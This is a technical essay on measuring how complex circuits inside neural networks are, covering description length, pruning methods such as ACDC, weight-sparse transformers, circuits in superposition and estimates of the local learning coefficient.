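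Circuits may be too small for the constant to be negligible. A 1,000-byte interpreter is 8,000 bits long, fifty times the length of our 160-bit circuit. For the constant to be only 1% of the total, the circuit would need about 800,000 bits, or 100,000 eight-bit weights. Even a 200-bit interpreter would be longer than our circuit. We could also design a language in which a single bit describes this particular circuit, and the theorem would still hold.

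The choice of language can reverse a comparison. For example, if one circuit's weights follow a cosine and another's repeat a short pattern, the first circuit is simpler in a language with a built-in cosine but no command for repetition, and the second is simpler in a language with repetition but no cosine. The theorem only settles comparisons where the difference exceeds the constant, and the decomposition conjecture is about small circuits, whose differences may not be that large.

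A more practical reply is to fix one code before looking at any circuits. The lengths are then meaningful relative to that code, and some codes are better justified than others. One candidate is the prior that regularises a network. Vaintrob and Hänni's reduced entropy is in effect a description length in this code, since it is minus the logarithm of a prior probability. Another candidate is the distribution that Yang and colleagues use, which comes from the training procedure. Both base the code on how the network came about instead of on the describer's taste, though they may give different lengths for the same circuit.

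We could also spread the constant over many circuits. If a network contains 10,000 circuits of 100 bits each, an 8,000-bit interpreter adds less than 1% to the total. But if we describe all the circuits in a single message, merging them tends to shorten it. Two cosine circuits take 33 bits each, or 66 bits if described separately. A joint description takes 57 bits because it specifies "list or rule" and names the cosine only once. Apart from a few bits to mark where each circuit ends, a joint description never has to be longer than separate ones, and it is shorter whenever the circuits have something in common.

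The 9 bits saved measure how much the two circuits share, and for fully independent circuits the saving should be close to zero. But the saving is also close to zero if we cut a single circuit of 20 patternless weights in half, since each half takes 80 bits and the whole takes 160. So we can't use a low saving to tell whether we have separated two circuits or split one.

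## How many weights are left when a circuit is pruned?

Pruning both isolates a circuit and measures its size. A researcher picks a task, removes every part of the network that isn't needed for it, and counts the weights or connections that remain. The count is in effect a description length in a crude code, where each remaining weight counts as one unit, whatever its value, and each removed weight counts as zero. Counting weights doesn't require a learning curve or a written explanation, so it is easier to apply to part of a network than most ways of counting bits.

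The number of weights left depends on the tolerance, on what replaces the removed parts, and most of all on the task. The task also determines the circuit's boundaries, so pruning for two unrelated tasks together produces a single "circuit" that does both.

### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the work of finding a circuit, which had been done by hand. ACDC treats the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually layers of neurons and attention heads (which move information from one token to another), and an edge carries the output of one node to a later one. Each edge stands for many weights, so counting edges is much coarser than counting weights.

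The researcher supplies prompts on which the network does the task, matching "corrupted" prompts in which the task is absent, and a threshold τ. In one task, the language model GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Take the node closest to the output and one of the edges that lead into it. Replace what the edge carries with the stored activation from the corrupted prompt.
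3. Compare the output with that of the full network, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for the other edges into this node, then move to the next node back, until no nodes are left.

For the number task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

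The count can change a lot with the threshold. In another task, a small transformer with four attention-only layers predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. The last column of the table shows how much higher the network scores the right name than the wrong ones.

| Circuit | Edges | Divergence from the full network | Right name minus wrong names |
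|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one researchers had worked out by hand, which is encouraging for the algorithm. But both circuits score wrong names above the right one on average. A divergence of 1.2 means the circuit typically gives a token about 30% of the probability that the full network gives it. The 258-edge circuit does the task slightly better than the full network but is more than seven times as large as the 34-edge circuit, so neither number can be called the single size of the docstring circuit.

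The threshold limits only the increase in divergence from each removal, and these increases add up. At τ = 0.005 the total divergence is 66 times the threshold, so a researcher who wants to keep the total within a particular limit has to try several thresholds and measure the total for each.

A large threshold can also prune whole parts of a mechanism. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the right answer in a task about who receives an object. ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds, where it also kept many heads that nobody had identified as part of the circuit.

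### What takes the place of a removed part

A removed part still has to output something, so researchers set its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resampling). ACDC normally resamples, using activations from the corrupted prompt.

Suppose a neuron always has an activation of about 5, and the next layer uses that value as a constant. Setting the activation to zero breaks the computation, so the neuron counts as part of the circuit. Mean ablation and resampling leave the activation at about 5, so the neuron doesn't count under those methods. Suppose another neuron varies with something irrelevant to the task, and the circuit works when that neuron is fixed at its average value but fails at its extremes. Mean ablation removes it, while resampling may have to keep it.

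The choice between corrupted prompts and zeros can have a large effect on the count. When Conmy and colleagues pruned the docstring network at τ = 0.067, scoring it by the gap between right and wrong names instead of by the divergence, they were left with 98 edges using corrupted prompts and 177 using zeros. The larger circuit was also worse, with a divergence of 3.35 compared with 0.67. Zeros gave better circuits on a different task, continuing a repeated pattern. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the true circuit perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted prompts.

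Resampling from a matched prompt can't detect anything that the two prompts have in common. In the compiled transformers, ACDC missed every component that depended only on a token's position until the researchers scrambled the positions in the corrupted prompts. Researchers at OpenAI had the same problem in a task about the type of a variable. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so resampling missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Circuits easily got good scores with this method, but they were unsatisfying. Resampling from arbitrary training text was a much stricter test than mean ablation, which the OpenAI researchers chose as a compromise.

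### Networks trained to have few weights

Circuits pruned from ordinary language models are often too large to understand, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense networks and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

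The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks that require a choice between two tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To prune a model, they put an on/off switch on every node. A node here is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the activations that run through the whole model. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. When a node was off, the researchers replaced its activation with its average value, which is called mean ablation. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, at which the right token gets a probability of about 86%, and then counted the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

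The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same loss on the training text. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine weights. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model still does the task almost perfectly when everything outside this circuit is ablated. More generally, ablating only a task's circuit severely harms the model's performance on that task.

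A full description of a circuit with nine weights would also have to identify which nine they are. Gao and colleagues note that this takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the count of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights. Identifying nine weights out of a million takes about 160 bits, not including their values. If doubling the network's width raises the total to four million, each weight takes about two more bits to identify, even though the pruned circuit still has nine weights.

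A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested was less simple. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers also merged some redundant parts by hand, deleting one and scaling up another to compensate. This lowers the count, but they warn that it can hide superposition if used freely.

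Among models of the same total size, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

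The factor of 16 could mean that dense models use more complicated algorithms, or that they spread similar algorithms over more weights. One experiment supports the second explanation. The nesting circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. If the algorithms are alike, much of the difference in weight count comes from how the weights are arranged.

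*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examined whether single weights can be explained individually. The researchers tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. They could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far larger than in the dense ones. This supports counting weights as units in sparse networks more than in dense ones.

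### Searching for the smallest circuit

ACDC tests each edge once, in a fixed order, and can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose an output needs either edge *a* alone or edges *b* and *c* together. If ACDC tests *a* first, it removes *a*, because *b* and *c* are enough, and then keeps both of those edges. If it tests *b* first, it removes *b* and *c* and keeps only *a*. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on the repeated-pattern task.

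A better algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks made of ordinary layers of neurons and measured a circuit's size by its number of neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network after the rest of the network is removed.

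| Problem | On one given input | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Approximate the size of the smallest sufficient circuit | hard in all five senses studied | hard in all five senses studied |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
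| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | efficient | open |

No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P is the counterpart of NP for counting. Making the network shallow or looking only for small circuits does not remove the difficulty.

All five senses of approximation are quite demanding. An efficient algorithm can't guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage we choose. It also can't reliably find the smallest circuit, even if it is allowed to use randomness, fail on a few networks, or occasionally take very long. These results don't by themselves rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

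A more modest goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which must contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks it but may contain others that are superfluous. We can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

These proofs concern the worst case, and the problem could be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. Even if trained networks are no easier, an upper limit on the smallest count may be enough to show that a circuit is simple. Any circuit that passes the test gives such a limit, just as any program that prints an object gives an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity.

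Circuit sizes are harder to compare, because they can depend more on the search method than on the circuit. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with trained switches than with a method that ranks nodes by estimated importance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients. For models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

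The factor of 16 between dense and sparse models is also a ratio of two upper limits. The researchers tuned their pruning separately for each model and task, using 256 runs for each, so I doubt that a poor search on the dense models explains most of the difference, though it could explain some of it.

### Several circuits for one task

Even an exhaustive search may not identify a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

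They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 for the whole network. The median rose from 38 interpretations for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five, though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

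This is a bigger problem for the idea of a single circuit than for the count, because the size of the smallest circuit that passes the test is one number even if ten circuits share it. The 85 circuits also include every subgraph that works, not just the smallest ones. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

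The decomposition conjecture, however, depends on which weights each circuit contains, not only how many, because it divides a network's weights among circuits. Suppose two circuits of 20 weights each pass the test for task A, but one shares 15 weights with the circuit for task B and the other shares none. The count for task A is 20 either way, but whether the two tasks have independent circuits depends on which circuit we pick for task A.

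A stricter test could reduce the number of candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. Gao and colleagues check that ablating the circuit ruins the task. Their check would reject both candidates in the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, since each can stand in for the other. Rejecting both seems right to me if the aim is to find everything the network uses for the task, but the resulting circuit then includes the backup and is no longer the smallest one that works.

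Networks that do more at once may also have fewer alternative circuits for each task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of interpretations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. A network that has to fit many circuits into the same weights, as the conjecture supposes, might have less room for spare ones. However, the experiment went up to only six logic gates, so the result may not hold for language models.

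### Circuits spread thinly over many weights

The count also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose two consecutive layers have 100 activations each, and a matrix reads one direction in the first layer and writes to one direction in the second. If both directions line up with single activations, the matrix has one nonzero weight, equal to 1. If both are spread evenly over all 100 activations, it has 10,000 weights of 0.01. The two matrices differ only by rotations of the activations, so the count fails the second of the five tests wherever such rotations don't change what the network computes.

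Neurons don't allow such rotations, but a circuit can be spread over many neurons too. In 2024 Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research described how to use superposition to pack many small networks into a large one. They estimated that, ignoring logarithmic factors, T small networks with n weights each fit into a network of about zTn weights if at most z of the small networks are active at once. The number of small networks that fit therefore grows with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons. Their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, and Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected the construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025).

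The corrected version packs T circuits, each d neurons wide, into a network D neurons wide, where the circuits have more neurons in total than the network does. Each circuit neuron gets S copies among the network's neurons, and no two circuit neurons from different circuits share more than one of them. The next layer reads a circuit neuron by averaging its copies. The network's weight matrix is the sum of what all the circuits need:

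W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ

Here wₜ is the weight matrix of circuit t, Uₜ averages the copies in the previous layer, and Eₜ writes the result to the copies in the next layer.

The sharing causes errors. Active circuits leak some of their signal into inactive ones, and in the next layer this leaks back as noise. Without any correction the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer and soon swamp the signal. The construction prevents this by using the flat part of the ReLU: if an inactive circuit's neurons have negative inputs, a little noise leaves their output at zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq give the leading errors that remain, up to constant factors:

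- In inactive circuits, √(zd/D) from the first layer on.
- In active circuits, √((z − 1)d/D) in the first layer.
- In active circuits, √((l − 1)zTd²/D²) in layer l, from the second layer on.

For the average error to stay small, √(zTd²/D²) has to be small. For the error to stay small in every circuit on every input, √(z² log(T) Td²/D²) has to be small as well, which limits the number of circuits to

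T_max = Õ(D²/(z²d²))

where the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. Doubling the width makes room for about four times as many circuits. If the network only had to store features and not compute with them, the capacity would grow exponentially with the width.

If a large network 1,000 neurons wide contains 500 circuits, each four neurons wide, the circuits have 2,000 neurons per layer in total, twice as many as the large network. With two circuits active at a time, the term for the average error is about 0.13 and the term for the worst case is about 0.45. If each circuit neuron has six copies, as in a later post, *Rotations in Superposition*, each of a circuit's 16 weights between two layers becomes 36 weights in the large network (six copies times six copies), all one sixth as large as the original. The circuit therefore takes up 576 weights.

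If we prune the network for this circuit's task only by deleting weights, we have to keep most of the 576, because deleting copies of a neuron weakens the signal. If we can also rescale the remaining weights, one copy of each neuron is enough, which brings the count back to 16. The other 560 weights protect the circuit from noise from other circuits, and they look redundant only because pruning has switched those circuits off. The count therefore depends on how crowded the network is as well as on what the circuit computes.

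The problem may be limited in practice, for two reasons. First, even the spread-out circuit uses only 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer. Linsefors expects something similar of any network that computes in superposition over several layers, because a connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments, toy networks connected circuits to few neurons only when they had to filter noise. Second, Arora and colleagues repeated a case study on real language models, using plain neurons where earlier researchers had used learned features, and got similar results. These findings suggest that a packed circuit's count may be small compared with the network, but they don't show that the count is right.

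A more thorough solution would be to count each circuit's weights in its own coordinates. In the packing construction, the network's weight vector is exactly the sum of one vector per circuit, like the parameter components of Braun and colleagues, and each vector comes from a circuit with 16 weights per layer. But to count the weights this way, we would already have to know how to split the sum into these vectors.

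## What does the local learning coefficient say about a circuit?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights of a trained network can vary before the loss rises. If they can vary in many ways, the LLC is low and the network counts as simple, even if it has billions of weights. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

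The LLC avoids the main weakness of a pruned parameter count, because it stays the same when we describe the weights in other coordinates. Its own weakness is that it describes a limit in which the tolerance shrinks to zero, whereas every estimate for a large network uses a tolerance well above zero. (Vaintrob and Hänni's reduced entropy instead keeps the tolerance fixed and lets the width grow.)

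### How the room for error shrinks

Suppose the weights w* of a trained network are at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε higher. As we lower the tolerance ε, this volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe discovered:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) applied the law to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, which makes λ the *local* learning coefficient.

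Three losses, each with two weights, show what λ measures. Both weights range from −1 to 1, so their possible pairs of values fill a square of area 4. Each loss is zero when both weights are zero.

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights within the tolerance form a disc. Halving ε halves its area, so λ is 1.
- If the loss is w₁², the weight w₂ has no effect. The weights within the tolerance form a strip of width 2√ε that runs across the whole square, and λ is 1/2.
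- If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero. The weights within the tolerance form a cross with curved arms, and λ is 1/4.

To specify weights within the tolerance, we need enough bits to single out this region from the rest of the square. The law gives λ log₂(1/ε) as the leading term. The table compares this term with the exact number of bits at ε = 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004).

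| Loss | Area within the tolerance | λ | Leading bits | Exact bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 8 | 8.3 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 2 | 1.2 |

For w₁²w₂⁴, the leading term is 2 bits, but we actually need only 1.2 because the constant c still matters at this tolerance. The LLC measures how the number of bits grows rather than the total. Lau and colleagues describe it as the number of extra bits we need to halve an error that is already small.

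The multiplicity can matter too. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the loss u²v² as a test case. This loss has the same λ as w₁², but its multiplicity is 2, which adds a logarithmic factor that makes the region almost four times as large at ε = 2⁻⁸. Specifying the region therefore takes about 2 bits instead of 4.

### Half the parameter count, or less

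In a regular model, each setting of the weights gives a different function, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the minimum. The distance the weights can move in each direction before the loss rises by ε is then proportional to √ε. With d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Steeper curvature changes only the constant, not λ. If the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in some direction, the distance in that direction is ten times shorter, and specifying the weights takes 3.3 more bits at every tolerance.

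The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a neural network is usually less than half its number of parameters because some directions in weight space have little or no effect on the loss. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and an unused direction contributes nothing. A change in one weight can also cancel a change in another. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)², which depends only on the sum of two weights, so its LLC is 1/2 rather than 1.

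The outgoing weights of a duplicated neuron behave just like u and v. Hinton and van Camp's code encodes both of them, but the LLC counts only their sum. If we shift the incoming weights in opposite directions in the two copies, the effects cancel only approximately, so with a smooth activation function the loss rises as the fourth power of the shift. A neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all of which the data determine, has an LLC of 5.5. Adding an identical copy raises the LLC to 8, while half the parameter count rises to 11. Duplicating neurons therefore changes the LLC, but by less than it changes a count of weights.

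The LLC handles changes of coordinates better. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. A matrix with a single weight of 1 therefore has the same LLC as the rotated version with 10,000 weights of 0.01, provided the rotation doesn't affect what the network computes.

### The link to description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a theorem that connects λ to two-part codes, which describe first a model and then the data. Their code works as follows:

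1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of probability distributions that the network can produce. The list is fine enough that everything else the network can produce is within ε of some entry.
2. They give each entry a string whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that produces nearly that distribution. Distributions that many different weights produce get short strings.
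3. The sender finds the distribution that best fits the data, sends the string for the nearest entry on the list, and then sends the data in a code based on that entry.

A smaller ε gives a better fit and so shortens the data, but it lengthens the string for the distribution. The best choice for n data points is an ε proportional to 1/n, since n data points can't justify any finer distinctions. The total is then longer than the message of someone who knew the true distribution from the start by

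λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. A regular model with 1,000 weights has a λ of 500, so with a million data points the leading term is about 10,000 bits. A degenerate model with the same number of weights but a λ of 100 needs only about 2,000.

The theorem assumes that the network can match the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent. It also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series), which rules out ReLU networks. Because the words of a text are not independent, Urdshals and colleagues propose treating each full context window of text as one data point for language models, though they acknowledge that assuming independence is a severe weakness in this setting. The bounded O(1) terms are also a problem for small circuits. If λ is 5 and n is 1,000,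 the leading term is only about 50 bits, and the bounded terms could easily be as large.

The formula also implies that the best solution depends on the amount of data. Suppose a network can learn either a simple solution with λ = 10 or a more complicated one with λ = 100 whose loss is 0.01 nats lower. The simple solution gives the shorter message up to about 104,000 data points, and the complicated one does after that. A network could therefore replace one circuit with another during training even if the task stays the same.

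### Estimating the LLC

Researchers can't measure V(ε) directly in a space with a billion dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near w* and record how much the loss rises on average. They draw weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate the LLC as

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the training loss. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draws are weighted towards low loss, and the localisation strength γ keeps them close to w*. Lau and colleagues make the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step.

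The estimator works because the sampled weights move less far in steep directions. In any direction where the loss rises quadratically, it rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, however sharp the curve, so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power gives 1/4.

This reasoning ignores γ. Ji and colleagues show what happens with γ included when the loss is quadratic. A direction with curvature μ then contributes

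½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. With these settings, a direction with curvature 100 contributes 0.45, close to the full 1/2, but one with curvature 1 contributes only 0.045. Most directions that the data determine only weakly therefore add almost nothing to the estimate. If γ were 30, the direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.25. The estimate is thus closer to a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/nβ, a cutoff that the researcher chooses.

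In theory, β should be 1/log n, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with that value. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a more principled way to choose settings, by finding ones that reproduce the known LLCs of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function. Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights. But settings that suit a linear network may not suit a transformer, and there are no exact values for large transformers to check against. The theory is incomplete even for networks with a single hidden layer, for which *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper limit.

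Without true values, researchers mostly compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The settings that usually favour simpler solutions gave lower LLCs, as we would expect of a complexity measure, and higher accuracy on new images. But this is only weak evidence that the estimates are the right size.

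Another problem is that a network's weights may not be at a minimum in the middle of training. Cai works out what happens on a slope with no curvature. The draws drift downhill, so their average loss is lower than the loss at the starting point, and the estimated LLC is negative. Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss among the draws, which doesn't require a baseline. On a slope, this estimate is positive, but it depends on how tightly the researcher confines the draws. The variance also includes noise from measuring the loss on small batches of data, which Cai subtracts. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training.

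*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit by measuring the volume at a fixed tolerance. This needs fewer samples and allows comparisons between networks that have little in common. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ at ε = 2⁻⁸, it would give the 1.2 bits we need instead of the exponent 1/4. The volume seems to me the more natural quantity for a circuit with a stated tolerance, although, unlike the LLC, it depends on the choice of coordinates.

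### Testing the LLC by compressing language models

If a low LLC means a short description, networks with low LLCs should also be easier to compress. One common method is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of n_q evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument for how many values a network needs. Rounding divides the space of d weights into small cells, and a cell should have no more volume than the region within the tolerance. This leads to a number of bits per weight of about

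log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

For a regular model, where λ is d/2, this gives 4 bits per weight at ε = 2⁻⁸.

The argument is based on volumes, not shapes. For the loss w₁², the formula gives 2 bits for each of the two weights. But 2 bits give cells 1/2 wide, and the strip within the tolerance is only 1/8 wide, so w₁ needs 4 bits and w₂ needs none. The total of 4 bits is right, but a method that rounds all weights equally needs 8. The formula therefore describes how well an ideal method could compress a network, and ordinary quantisation may do much worse.

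Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and looked for the smallest n_q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 means the model typically gives the right token about 40% less probability. Within each model, checkpoints with higher LLCs needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the relationship was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line).

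The impressive fit is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits and plotted n_q itself, whereas the formula predicts a straight line for its logarithm. Over a short range, either plot can look straight. More importantly, the LLC and n_q both rise during training, and plotting n_q against the training step gives similar curves. Many other quantities that grow during training would probably also correlate with n_q.

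The estimated LLCs are also far too small for the formula. They were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. If λ is 500 for the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and limit their claims to comparisons within one model at fixed settings.

They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models, with less regular results:

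| Method | What they measured | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | Number of values needed | Close to a straight line over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Number of values needed | Rises, but with worse linear fits |
| Replacing matrices with products of smaller ones | Share of parameters needed | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
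| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Amount of noise tolerated | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | Amount of noise tolerated | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss at each share of heads kept | Not plotted because the curves were too irregular |

Pruning is the most relevant of these methods for circuits, but it is the only one we have no comparison for. The experiment also removed whole heads at random, while a circuit search is meant to remove the parts that matter least. We therefore can't tell from the Pythia results whether a circuit with a low LLC also has a low pruned parameter count.

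### The LLC of a part

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to parts of a network. The weight-refined LLC freezes all other weights at their trained values and measures how the volume shrinks when only the part's weights can vary. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on different data, such as computer code. Combining the two restrictions gives the complexity of one part for one kind of input. The estimator is the same, except that only the chosen weights move during sampling. Any measure of a part's complexity has to specify the part's task and what happens to the rest of the network. Here, the task is to keep the loss low on the chosen data, and the rest of the network stays fixed.

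Wang and colleagues applied these versions to the 16 attention heads of a small two-layer transformer and tracked them through training. Heads with the same role had similar LLC curves, and an automatic clustering of the curves matched a classification based on the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, the induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many common sequences of tokens. This agrees with description length, which is also lower for a rule than for a long list.

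The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Ablating each head showed that that head mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

These results depended on whole training curves. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone. The curves help identify what a head does, but the conjecture requires a number for a circuit that already exists.

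Later work has partly moved from LLCs to susceptibilities, which describe how a component responds to a small change in the data and use the same kind of random draws. *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate known groups of attention heads in a model with three million parameters, and names the quality of the sampling as its main limitation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tested whether plain random noise around the weights would work as well as the usual draws, which depend on the loss. In the smallest Pythia model, a clustering algorithm found 510 clusters with the usual draws and 288 with plain noise, and plain noise distinguished less well between components. So the draws contain information about the loss around the weights, even if the LLC estimates are badly scaled.

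### A check against a known circuit

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues compared LLC estimates with a circuit they had identified in a billion-parameter version of Pythia. The task was to close nested brackets of several kinds in the right order. They first assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and layers of neurons), using only ablations and similar interventions. They then looked at how the loss changes around the weights of each component.

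Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they made the localisation strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the localisation, not the loss. They therefore accepted draws only from a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in ordinary text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the LLC measures complexity, because ablation measures how much a component matters, and a simple component can be indispensable.

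In the training curves, the circuit's components came to matter more, but their estimated LLCs hardly rose. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the components growing stronger along directions that the data had already constrained. This seems like the right behavior for a measure of complexity, because amplifying a signal doesn't make the computation behind it more complicated.

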